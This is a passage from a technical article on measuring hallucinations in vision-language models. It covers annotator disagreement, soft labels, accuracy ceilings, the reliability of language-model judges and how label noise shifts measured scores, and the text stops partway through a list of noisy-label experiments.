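Dropping the statements that annotators disagree on makes a benchmark less like real use, because people do photograph cluttered rooms and ask about half-hidden things. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, models were generally less accurate on sentences that divided the annotators. Keeping only the unanimous ones would have left 92 of the 225 sentences with photographs and made the models look better than they did on the full set.

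GPT-4o's accuracy on the random questions rose from 85.8% on POPE to 91.2% on POPE-R, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from dropping questions, because the revision also corrected labels. For all six combinations of model and method, the published share of "yes" answers is identical to two decimal places before and after the revision. This would be unlikely if many questions had been dropped, so corrected labels probably account for most of the increase.

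POPE-R's creators also moved some inferential cases to a separate set, POPE-C, which they use to measure creativity. In one, a girl holds a Wii game controller and no TV is visible. A model that reports a TV hallucinates by POPE's rules but earns a point on POPE-C. Yet they count inferring a laptop from a keyboard as a hallucination, so the distinction depends on how reasonable they found each guess. Five of the six published POPE-C scores are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that the set has very few questions.

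The last treatment keeps the votes as soft labels, each of which is the share of annotators who chose a label. In SHEEP's French answer about the black sheep, all three annotators marked "mouton noir" ("black sheep"), two marked the words after it and one marked the opening "Le", so the soft labels are 1, ⅔ and ⅓. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* prompts a model to predict these shares by estimating how likely three annotators would be to agree that a span is hallucinated.

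One way to score such predictions is cross-entropy. If a share s of annotators marked an item and a hallucination detector gives it a probability q, the loss is

−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q)

For a soft label of ⅔, a prediction of 0.67 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.64 (with natural logarithms), and a prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 1.54. Both predictions would be correct against the majority label, but the second has a higher loss because it is overconfident.

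Soft labels need several annotators per item, and with only three they are imprecise. If people are evenly divided on an item, all three annotators will still agree a quarter of the time. A soft label also doesn't distinguish a reasonable minority view from a mistake, since both appear as one vote in three. A model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for the votes. Riedler and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.15 between models' uncertainty about photographs and measures of human uncertainty.

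Researchers can also avoid ambiguous items from the start, as Hong and colleagues do with images that lack the requested detail. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds scenes that suggest an object but do not contain it. Such images make it easier to tell a hallucination from a reasonable inference, but they test how models handle images designed to mislead them, and results on ordinary photographs may differ.

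### The limit set by disagreement

When annotators disagree, no single answer can match all of them. Suppose three people label each item, and they are unanimous on 60% of items and split two to one on the other 40%. A predictor that always gives the majority label will match a randomly chosen one of the three

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × ⅔ = 86.7%

of the time. No predictor that gives one label per item can do better on this test. In SHEEP's random answers, where all three annotators agreed on about 56% of items, the same calculation gives 85%. Against the majority labels, the same predictor would score 100%, so a score means little without knowing which comparison produced it.

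Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, a text-only study, gives the general form. If pᵢ(y) is the probability that a random annotator gives item i the label y, the smallest possible error over M items is

(1/M) × Σᵢ (1 − max_y pᵢ(y))

In the example, this is 0.40 × ⅓ = 13.3%.

Agreement between annotators, which researchers sometimes use as the limit instead, is too low. Two of the three annotators in the example agree on only 0.60 + 0.40 × ⅓ = 73.3% of items, well below the predictor's 86.7%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations. A model trained on labels from two simulated annotators reached an average F1 of 0.67 against them, while they reached only 0.58 against each other. The model consistently predicted the more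 likely label, while each annotator sometimes chose the less likely one. A model can therefore exceed human agreement without having any information the annotators lack.

The 86.7% overstates how often the majority label would match a new annotator, because the same three votes determine both the label and the score. When people are evenly divided on an item, the majority label matches the three votes 75% of the time on average, but it would match a new annotator's vote only 50% of the time.

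If the votes are independent, the pattern in the example fits a true limit anywhere from about 73% to 84%. The limit is 84% if every item is equally contentious, and 73% if some items are completely clear and the rest divide people evenly. Three votes per item are too few to tell where in this range the limit falls.

Inoshita avoids the circularity by estimating the limit from some annotators and scoring predictions against others. With seven emotion classes and about 3.4 annotators per text, estimates of the smallest possible error still ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of a typical classifier's errors were unavoidable.

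### Whether there is one true label

All these limits apply to agreement with people. They may also apply to accuracy, depending on whether an ambiguous item has a true label that some annotators missed.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers often assume a single truth where there is none. Plank distinguishes errors, such as lapses of attention, from human label variation, in which people give different labels for good reasons. Reducing this variation to one label discards information about the item and trains models to favour one acceptable answer over others. Plank cites a text-only study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, and recommends publishing every annotator's labels. But Plank accepts that one true label makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird.

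The opposing view is that votes are only evidence about the truth. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes that each item has a correct "oracle" label that nobody observes, and treats human labels as imperfect estimates of it. On this view, a model that disagrees with most people may be right, as the V* example shows. In such cases, a soft label would record people's errors in seeing the image as legitimate disagreement.

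*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides text-only evidence of both mistakes and real disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and wrote an explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. They rejected at least one of their own labels on 37.6% of the pairs, which means that many apparent differences of opinion were mistakes. After they withdrew those labels, the average pair still had 1.5 different labels, down from 1.76. Some annotators may have withdrawn labels in deference to the others, since they could see how many explanations supported each label.

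Other researchers take a middle position. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that disagreement is either useful information or noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks on a spectrum, from those where clearer instructions would resolve most disagreements to those where the answer depends on personal beliefs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes among a truth shared by all annotators, each annotator's own reading of the item, the item's difficulty, the annotator's habits, and momentary noise. Using a single true label is reasonable if the annotators' own readings barely differ.

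The case for a single correct hallucination label is strongest when people disagree because the image is unclear. A fork either is or is not on the distant table, and a sharper photograph could show which. Whether an object counts as a dining table depends on how the category is defined, and researchers who choose different definitions can both be right. "The man is a teacher" is harder to label. He either is or is not a teacher, but the label records whether the photograph supports the claim, so proof of his job from another source would not settle it.

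## Language models as judges

Labeling the 20,000 answers in SHEEP took 47 annotators about a month. A language model judge can label far more answers without any annotators. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) used one to label the answers that eight vision-language models each gave to 10,000 questions. The accuracy of a judge's labels depends heavily on what the judge receives and how its prompt defines a hallucination.

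### Judges that receive only text

*HALP* uses GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 receives the question, a reference answer and the evaluated model's answer, but not the image, and returns a single label. Under its lenient instructions, it should mark an answer as hallucinated only if the answer contradicts the reference, mentions objects that are not in the image or is completely wrong. It should accept paraphrases and correct details that the reference leaves out.

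GPT-4 can't check whether extra details in an answer are correct without the image. Suppose the question is "What colour is the kettle in the kitchen photograph?" and the reference answer is "red". The next table compares two judges that don't receive the photograph. The strict judge rejects anything the reference does not mention, while the lenient one accepts plausible additions.

| Answer | Correct label | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
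|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "Red. It is on a white stove." | Supported | Hallucinated | Supported |
| "Red. It is next to a microwave." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Supported |

The strict judge wrongly rejects the stove, and the lenient judge misses the microwave. Rewording the prompt can't fix both errors, because neither judge has any evidence about either object.

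*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with questions that a judge can grade without the image. For each of 258 COCO photographs, a vision-language model picks an object that is there and a similar-looking one that is not, such as a newspaper and a magazine. Some questions ask whether one of them is in the image. Others assume that an absent object is present, for example by asking whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half. The judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, only has to decide whether the answer gives the expected "yes" or "no" to the first kind of question, or rejects the false assumption in the second.

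These labels are only as accurate as the lists of present and absent objects. When Wang and colleagues checked a sample against the photographs, one of 114 objects listed as absent and two of 43 listed as present failed the check.

### Judges that receive the image

Mickus and colleagues used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 as their judge and gave it the photograph, the question and the answer. It returned one of six letters, five for SHEEP's types of error and one for no hallucination, with no explanation. It had no reference answer, so every label depended on how well it interpreted the photograph.

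Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSCAN*, supply both the image and a reference answer. Their judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, estimates the probability that the answer agrees with this evidence, contradicts it or can't be verified from it. They average the probabilities over several rounds and mark the answer as hallucinated if

p(contradicts) + p(unverifiable) > p(agrees)

The three probabilities add up to 1, so this happens whenever p(agrees) is below 0.5. Suppose the judge gives "It is early morning" a 45% probability of agreeing with the image, 10% of contradicting it and 45% of being unverifiable. The sentence counts as hallucinated, although a contradiction is unlikely.

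*Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RSHBench, a benchmark of 371 questions about satellite and aerial images. The judges receive the image, the question, a reference answer, and the evaluated model's reasoning and final answer. They return a label, along with the types of error, the visual evidence for the decision and a short justification.

All of these judges can misinterpret the image. One that misreads the kitchen tin as SPICE will accept the caption's mistake, and one that overlooks the kettle may reject a correct mention of it. A reference answer helps only with the details it covers. Asking for evidence makes a label easier for a person to check, but a vision-language model also produces the evidence and may hallucinate it.

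### Splitting an answer into claims

FaithScore, which Jing and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to check the statements in an answer separately. It has three steps:

1. A language model picks out the parts of the answer that describe the image and leaves out opinions and general commentary.
2. A language model splits those parts into atomic claims.
3. A vision-language model compares each claim with the image.

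The score is the share of claims that pass. Two of the four claims in "A blue kettle sits on the stove beside a microwave" are true, so a perfect checker would score it 0.5. UniHD, which adds an object detector and a web search, follows the same general plan.

Each step can introduce errors that later steps do not correct. If the second step drops the word "blue", no later step will check the colour. Tong and colleagues list this and the cost of running several models as weaknesses of such pipelines. Models are also far from perfect at the final check, as Jing and colleagues found when they tested them as checkers.

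Small error rates add up if researchers turn the results into one label per answer. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, all of them true, and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims at random. The chance that it rejects at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

An evaluation that marks an answer as hallucinated if any claim fails would then mislabel 40% of such answers. FaithScore's measure is less sensitive to these errors, because wrongly rejecting one of ten claims lowers the score only from 1 to 0.9.

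Splitting also doesn't settle what counts as a hallucination, as Valjakka and colleagues point out. The checker still needs a rule for claims such as "It is early morning".

### How often judges agree with people

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of answers. Four such tests gave very different results.

| Study | Judge | Judge receives | Answers compared | Agreement |
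|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogilathota and colleagues | GPT-4 | Reference | 200 | 97% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-Flash | Expected answer or grading rule | 200 | 95.5% |
| Tong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Image and reference | 100 from each of four datasets | 95–99% |
| Mickus and colleagues, model outputs | Gemma 3 | Image | 9,200 | 46–57% |
| Mickus and colleagues, human-written answers | Gemma 3 | Image | 1,600 | 66% |

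In *HALP*, three experts labelled a sample of 200 answers with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, and GPT-4 disagreed with their consensus on six. This 97% agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4 detects hallucinations well, because it marked only about one answer in ten as hallucinated in the full dataset. If the sample was similar, it contained around 20 hallucinated answers, and a judge that never marked anything would have agreed with the experts about 90% of the time. The six disagreements could mean that GPT-4 missed almost a third of the hallucinated answers, or that it missed none and wrongly marked six other answers as hallucinated.

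Wang and colleagues had one person label 50 responses from each of four tasks without seeing the judge's labels. The person agreed with the judge on 98% of responses when the question asked directly about a similar-looking absent object. Agreement was 92% on the task the benchmark was built for, in which the question assumes that object is present. With only 50 responses, the true rate for that task could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

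*FaithSCAN* also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0.80 on VQAv2, 0.83 on HalLoc, 0.86 on HaloQuest and 0.95 on POPE. Together with the percentages, these values imply that the rarer label made up about 11% to 17% of each sample. Always giving the more common label would have produced 83% to 89% agreement. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did clearly better than that, but Tong and colleagues had first removed the answers that are hardest to label, those with ambiguous questions or faulty references.

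One disagreement in *FaithSCAN* shows how a judge can be too lenient. The question was how many pages are on a bed, and the reference answer was 8. The model answered "at least 6", and the judge accepted this. Tong and colleagues consider the judge's decision a mistake, although "at least 6" is literally true if there are 8.

In SHEEP, agreement was much lower, even though the label chosen by the judge, Gemma 3, counted as correct if at least one of the three annotators had chosen it. On the random model outputs, accuracy ranged from 46% for Qwen3-VL's answers to 57% for LLaVA-NeXT's. Mickus and colleagues report that most annotations of these answers contain no highlighted error. A judge that always chose "no hallucination" would therefore have matched at least one annotator on more than half of the answers, about as often as Gemma 3 did.

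### Why the results differ so much

The images are probably not the main reason. SHEEP takes many of its images and questions from HaloQuest, and in *FaithSCAN*, Qwen2.5-VL-32B agreed with people on 96% of HaloQuest answers.

However, the judges in the other three studies choose between two final labels, while Gemma 3 has to choose among six. If Gemma 3 labels a nonexistent microwave a mischaracterization and all three annotators label it an invention, its answer is marked wrong even though it detected the error. Mickus and colleagues found that invention and mischaracterization were often confused in this way.

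In *HALP*, GPT-4 judges each response against a reference answer. That answer is "yes" or "no" for about two thirds of the questions, so GPT-4 often only has to detect that "Yes, there is a bowl" contradicts "no". Gemma 3 has no reference answer when it judges SHEEP's answers, which can run to several paragraphs, so it has to find any errors by comparing the text with the photograph.

The mismatch between the definitions in SHEEP's prompt and its human guidelines may also lower agreement. A judge that followed the prompt and looked only for contradictions would accept "It is early morning", but annotators who followed the guidelines would mark it.

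Finally, SHEEP's annotators often disagreed, whereas the experts in *HALP* rarely did. Disagreement makes it harder for any judge to match the annotators, though accepting any one annotator's label partly offsets this. No study ran the same judge on both kinds of task, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

Human-written answers may still be useful for choosing a judge. Mickus and colleagues tested ten vision-language models as judges in four languages. Judges with higher F1 scores on human-written answers also tended to have higher F1 scores on the outputs of each of the five evaluated models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.92. But Gemma 3 was more accurate on human-written answers than on ordinary model outputs, so testing a judge on human-written answers can overstate its accuracy on ordinary outputs.

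### How the prompt changes the direction of errors

A judge may wrongly flag hallucinations more often than it misses them, or the reverse, and a few words in the prompt can change which error is more common. Valjakka and colleagues measured this in a text-only study. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered the same 300 questions, and one person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. The annotator could look up claims that could not be checked against the short reference answers. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two annotators' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.81.

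Seven judges then labelled the answers with different prompts. Under the strict prompt, any claim that the reference does not support is a hallucination, and the judge may not use outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, only contradictions and false details count as hallucinations.

The following table shows the results for Llama-3-8B's 300 answers, 134 of which the annotator had marked as hallucinated. Each cell gives the result with the strict prompt, then with the factual-correctness prompt.

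| Judge | Kappa | False hallucination labels | Missed hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 110 → 20 | 1 → 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 70 → 15 | 3 → 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 → 0.66 | 58 → 23 | 13 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 27 → 17 | 16 → 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 → 0.59 | 52 → 23 | 14 → 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 96 → 42 | 12 → 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 59 → 13 | 36 → 85 |

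The new prompt reduced false hallucination labels for every judge but increased missed hallucinations. The result was a large net improvement for GPT-5.4, which found hallucinations in 81% of Llama-3-8B's answers with the strict prompt and 47% with the new one, compared with the annotator's 45%. Claude Opus 4.7's labels barely changed because it had already accepted most of the correct additions with the strict prompt.

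Valjakka and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came from the definition or from the longer, more structured instructions around it. With GPT-5-mini, adding the same structure to the strict prompt did not help, and shortening the factual-correctness prompt did no harm, so the improvement came from the definition.

GPT-5.4 may have followed the strict prompt correctly, since that prompt counts true additions as hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same definition more loosely. Nobody labelled by hand whether the reference supported these answers, so the study can't show which judge followed the strict prompt better. It does show that two capable models can apply the same definition very differently, which is a problem for anyone who switches judges partway through a project.

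All seven small judges passed a test of the factual-correctness rule on simple examples, but Llama-3-8B then missed most of the hallucinations in real answers. With that prompt, its labels gave hallucination rates of 21% for Llama's answers, 22% for Gemma's and 13% for Mistral's, compared with the annotator's 45%, 38% and 51%. Mistral therefore appeared to be the most reliable of the three models when it was the least reliable.

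The improved prompt may help less with images. A judge can use general knowledge to recognise a false founding date for Paris, but not to check whether a particular kettle is next to a microwave. A judge that receives only text and accepts plausible additions would avoid many false hallucination labels but miss real hallucinations instead.

The choice of answers can also misrepresent a judge's errors. In SHEEP, Gemma 3 produced many false hallucination labels on the answers it had helped to select, but missed many hallucinations among the random ones. Gemma 3 had already marked many of the selected answers as hallucinated, so that set reveals its false hallucination labels but shows little about the hallucinations it misses.

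### Longer answers

With a strict prompt, each additional true detail in a correct answer can lead the judge to label the answer as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues tested this by removing the additional details and having the judge label the answers again. The share of supported answers with a false hallucination label fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, with 45 answers losing a false label and 4 gaining one.

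The strict prompt penalizes models that write more. Mistral's answers tended to be longer than the other models', and GPT-5.4 with this prompt marked 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinated, compared with 243 of Llama's and 238 of Gemma's. Mistral did make more factual errors, but the annotator found them in only 153 of its answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 176 of Mistral's answers.

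Length may have the opposite effect when a judge compares a long description with an image, since the judge could overlook one wrong number among many correct details. The experiment with shortened answers doesn't test this, because it used a text-only task and measured false hallucination labels.

### Leniency towards a judge's own answers

Researchers often worry that a judge will be too lenient with its own answers. In SHEEP, Gemma 3 marked its own answers as hallucinated less often than those of the other models. But it has 27 billion parameters and the others have about 8 billion, so it may have made fewer mistakes. A lower hallucination rate is evidence of leniency only if the judge also misses a larger share of its own hallucinations than of the other models'.

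The data from Valjakka and colleagues allow that comparison for two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These are the shares of hallucinated answers that each missed with the factual-correctness prompt:

| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% (own) | 51% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 33% (own) | 40% |

Both judges missed the most hallucinations in Mistral's answers, fewer in their own, and the fewest in the remaining model's. The order was the same with the strict prompt. These results show no sign that the judges were especially lenient toward their own answers, but two weak judges and one text-only task are not enough to rule out such leniency in other judges.

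Wang and colleagues used Qwen models both to build PVFH-Bench and to grade the responses, and a Qwen model came first. To check for favouritism within the model family, they had GPT-5.4-mini grade the same responses. Qwen3.5-Plus still came first, and its average accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The other two Qwen models' accuracy also changed by less than a point.

The largest change was for a model from another company, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, which lost 4.6 points and fell from second place to fourth. On the benchmark's main task, where the question treats an absent object as present because it looks similar to one in the image, its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 54.3%. Seed-2.0-Lite often wrote replies that pointed out, for example, that there was no magazine and then gave the position of the newspaper. Qwen3.5-Flash tended to count such replies as correct, and GPT-5.4-mini did so less often.

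The earlier agreement figure of 92% on this task did not suggest such a large change for one model. If the 50 responses had been split equally among the ten evaluated models, only five would have come from Seed-2.0-Lite. A judge can agree well with people on average and still be much too generous or too harsh towards a model with an unusual style.

### Visual errors shared with the evaluated model

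Like an object detector, a judge that receives the image may make the same visual mistake as the model whose answers it labels. The two models are sometimes closely related, as in *FaithSCAN*, where Qwen2.5-VL-32B labels answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. The reference answer prevents some of the resulting label errors there. If the model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether the image contains a cup, the judge can reject that answer because the reference is "no", even if the judge would have made the same mistake. The judge has no such check on details that the reference doesn't cover.

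PVFH-Bench suggests how common such mistakes could be. The ten models it tested recognised objects in the image 97% of the time on average, but in 22% of cases they also reported a similar-looking object that was absent. When a question assumed that the absent object was there, they failed to reject the assumption 56% of the time. A judge is in a somewhat similar position when it reads an answer that confidently describes a magazine and then looks at a photograph of a newspaper, although its instructions tell it to check.

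These figures are for models answering questions, not judging answers. To measure shared errors, researchers would need human labels for the answers a judge has assessed, so they could compare how often it misses hallucinations from related and unrelated models. The studies of image judges discussed above do not report this comparison, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Why agreement among judges does not establish accuracy

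Comparing several model judges is cheaper than collecting human labels, but it gives only a lower limit on their error rate. If two judges give different labels to 12% of answers, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 6%. Their agreement on the other 88% doesn't show that those labels are right, because both judges can make the same mistake.

In Valjakka and colleagues' results, for example, GPT-5.4 marked 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinated when given the strict prompt, and GPT-5-mini marked 268 with the same prompt. The two judges therefore agreed on at least 265 answers, or 88%. But GPT-5.4 matched the human labels for factual correctness on 52% of the answers, and GPT-5-mini on 60%. Both judges were given the same definition of hallucination, which was the wrong one for measuring factual correctness.

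Much of that agreement came from both judges marking almost everything as hallucinated. The agreement between RSHBench's judges is harder to explain this way, because it was also high after correction for chance. Liu and colleagues measured how often each of three judges gave the same label as the other two when those two agreed. They then compared all three with human labels on a random sample of 100 answers.

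| Judge | Agreement with the other two | Kappa | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 0.86 | 95% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-max | 90% | 0.81 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Gemini-3-pro | 79% | 0.57 | 67% | 0.32 |

By agreement with the other judges, Qwen3-max looks almost as good as GPT-5.2. Against people, it made five times as many errors.

The two comparisons used different sets of answers, which probably explains part of the gap. The judges' rates of agreement with the majority vote imply that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max disagreed on about 12% of all answers. On the 100 human-labelled answers, GPT-5.2 judged 95 correctly and Qwen3-max 75, so they must have disagreed on at least 20. The sample therefore had a higher share of disputed answers than the full set, and Qwen3-max may be more than 75% accurate overall.

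Liu and colleagues base their main results on a majority vote of the three judges, which may be less accurate than GPT-5.2 alone. Given the figures for the individual judges, the vote could be right on anywhere from 70 to all 100 of the human-labelled answers. GPT-5.2 would usually cast the deciding vote for the correct label if Qwen3-max and Gemini-3-pro erred on different answers, but they would outvote it if they erred on the same ones.

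Asking one judge several times has a similar limitation. It can reduce random variation, but it doesn't reveal errors the judge repeats every time, such as misreading a sign in the same way. Tong and colleagues found that their judge gave stable results over repeated rounds, but stable results can still contain such errors.

The choice of judge can also change which model appears to hallucinate more. On RSHBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 3.7 by Gemini-3-pro's labels (66.6% vs. 56.3%) but a lower one by GPT-5.2's (48.5% vs. 62.3%).

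The measured effect of RADAR also depends on the judge. RADAR, which Liu and colleagues propose for reducing hallucinations, has a model zoom in on the relevant part of an image before it answers. Adding it to GeoZero, a model for satellite images, lowered the hallucination rate from 52.6% to 40.7% by GPT-5.2's labels and from 47.4% to 34.8% by Qwen3-max's, but the rate hardly changed by Gemini-3-pro's. GPT-5.2's 95% agreement with people, though measured on only 100 answers, is a better reason to trust its result than Qwen3-max's similar finding, since the two judges might share a mistake.

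## How wrong test labels change a measured score

A hallucination detector that makes no mistakes still loses points wherever a test label is wrong. Its score is the test's score ceiling. When labels are wrong at random, every method's score moves towards chance, and no method is expected to beat the ceiling. But if a detector makes the same mistakes as the labeller, its score can rise instead, sometimes above the ceiling.

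### Accuracy

Take a hallucination detector that is right on a share A of the items, and a labeller that gets a random share e of the labels wrong. The hallucination detector earns a point when it and the label are both right. It also earns one when both are wrong, because with only two possible labels they then agree:

Measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a method with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74%. A perfect method scores 90%, and coin-flipping still scores 50%. The measured gap between any two methods is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of wrong labels, so a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8 here.

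### AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of items, one labelled hallucinated and one labelled supported. Let a be the share of hallucination labels that are wrong, b the share of "supported" labels that are wrong, and T the true AUROC. A random pair then falls into one of four groups:

| Item labelled hallucinated is really | Item labelled supported is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
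|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | Supported | (1 − a)(1 − b) | T |
| Supported | Hallucinated | ab | 1 − T |
| Supported | Supported | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | (1 − a)b | ½ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

Measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × T + (a + b)/2

A perfect hallucination detector has T = 1, so the ceiling on the measured score is 1 − (a + b)/2. The method in the earlier ten-sentence example had an AUROC of 0.83. If a were 0.20 and b were 0.05, a method with that AUROC would score 0.75 on a large test set, and a perfect one would score 0.875.

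Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this relation in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) derived it again from the different kinds of pair in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*. The 2015 paper also proved the same relation for balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes.

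The last column of the table assumes that, among items that are really supported, the hallucination detector gives mislabelled items the same distribution of scores as correctly labelled ones, and that the same holds among hallucinated items. This assumption fails if the labeller errs mainly on half-hidden objects and the detector is also less accurate on them.

### Rare hallucinations lower the ceiling

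The shares a and b are not the labeller's error rates. They also depend on how common hallucinations are, as in the earlier example of an object detector. Menon and colleagues give the conversion. Let π be the true share of hallucinated items, m the share of those that the labeller misses, and f the share of supported items that it wrongly marks. The share labelled hallucinated is then π′ = (1 − m)π + f(1 − π), and

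a = f(1 − π) ÷ π′

b = mπ ÷ (1 − π′)

The next table assumes a labeller that mislabels 5% of each group. The last column shows the measured AUROC of a hallucination detector whose true AUROC is 0.85.

| Items that are hallucinated | a | b | Accuracy ceiling | F1 ceiling | AUROC ceiling | True AUROC of 0.85 measured as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
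| 10% | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 2% | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

In all three rows the labeller is 95% accurate. When 2% of the items are hallucinated, a perfect hallucination detector gets an AUROC of only 0.64, because almost three quarters of the items labelled as hallucinated are actually supported. Most readers would take that score as a sign that the detector barely works. If a research group keeps the same labelling method while its models improve and hallucinate less often, hallucination detection will appear to get harder even if the detectors have not changed.

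### The ceiling on POPE

Neuhaus and Hein's corrections to POPE provide real values for a and b, with "yes" and "no" as the two classes. Among the questions they did not find ambiguous, about 10.8% of POPE's "yes" labels and about 1.8% of its "no" labels are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore match 89.2% of the "yes" labels and 98.2% of the "no" labels, an average of 93.7%. This average, called balanced accuracy, equals the AUROC when a method outputs only "yes" or "no". On F1, POPE's main measure, the same model would score 93.3%.

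A perfect model would score 94.5% on the random version, 93.2% on the popular one and 93.4% on the adversarial one. These scores don't depend on how the wrong labels are distributed, because a perfect model is marked wrong on exactly the questions with wrong labels. The assumption of independent errors matters only for models that make mistakes.

### From annotator agreement to error rates

Most datasets have no corrected version to compare with, but many come with an agreement coefficient. Under strong assumptions, the coefficient can be turned into an error rate.

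Suppose every item has a true label, and two annotators each get a share e of the items wrong, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 2e(1 − e) of the items. Free-marginal alpha is 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement, so

α_free = 1 − 4e(1 − e) = (1 − 2e)²

e = (1 − √α_free) ÷ 2

A majority vote of three such annotators is wrong when at least two of them are, which has a probability of 3e² − 2e³. Applied to the alphas that Mickus and colleagues report for whether an answer in SHEEP contains a hallucination, the formulas give:

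| Answers | Free-marginal alpha | Implied error of one annotator | Implied error of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model outputs | 0.41 | 18% | 9% |
| Judge-selected outputs | 0.46 | 16% | 7% |
| Human-written | 0.57 | 12% | 4% |
| Gemma 3's outputs | 0.50 | 15% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL's outputs | 0.30 | 23% | 13% |

On the random outputs, a perfect hallucination detector would be about 91% accurate against the majority labels. Its AUROC would be about 0.89 if 30% of the answers were really hallucinated, and 0.77 if 10% were.

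The same reasoning applies when a model judges the answers. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), a text-only study, tests its hallucination detectors against labels from GPT-4. To support the use of these labels, it cites an earlier comparison in which two people agreed with each other on 92% of answers and with GPT-4 on 93%. If all the errors were independent, each person would be wrong about 4% of the time and GPT-4 about 3%.

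These figures all assume that the annotators' errors are independent. If no two of the three annotators ever got the same answer wrong, their majority vote would always be right, even with an alpha of 0.41. But two departures from the assumptions that are more common make the majority labels less accurate than the table's figures.

Some answers may be harder to label than others. If 59% of the answers are so hard that annotators can only guess, and everyone gets the other 41% right, alpha is again 0.41, but each annotator is wrong on about 30% of the answers. The majority vote is also wrong on about 30%, because the majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess.

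Annotators may also make the same errors. If all three get the same 5% of answers wrong and err independently on the rest, an alpha of 0.41 implies that about 14% of the majority labels are wrong.

Evidence suggests that annotators tend to make the same errors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators for TRIVIA+, a text-only dataset of 3,224 answers to questions about reference documents. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their errors had been independent, two who agreed would have been right at least 92% of the time.

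*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* reports that, of the characters marked by at least one of SHEEP's three annotators, 80% to 86% were marked by only one. A majority vote on each character would discard all of those marks. Some of the disputed marks depend on the content of the text. Annotators marked locations that a model had correctly inferred from a picture but that the picture did not show explicitly, and they differed on whether to include a correct description attached to a misidentified thing. Such disagreements are unlikely to be independent mistakes, and many of them probably have no single true label.

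### When the labeller and the hallucination detector make the same mistakes

Chen and colleagues tested what happens to measured scores when test labels are wrong in different ways. They took the human labels of TRIVIA+ as correct and made four noisy versions:

- **Random flips:** they reversed 15% of the labels at random.
- **Dissenting annotators:** they picked annotators at random and used all of those annotators' labels that differed from the final ones, until 15% were wrong. This imitates gaps in training.
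- **Dissenting labels:** they replaced final labels with individual dissenting votes until 15% were wrong. This imitates poor quality control.
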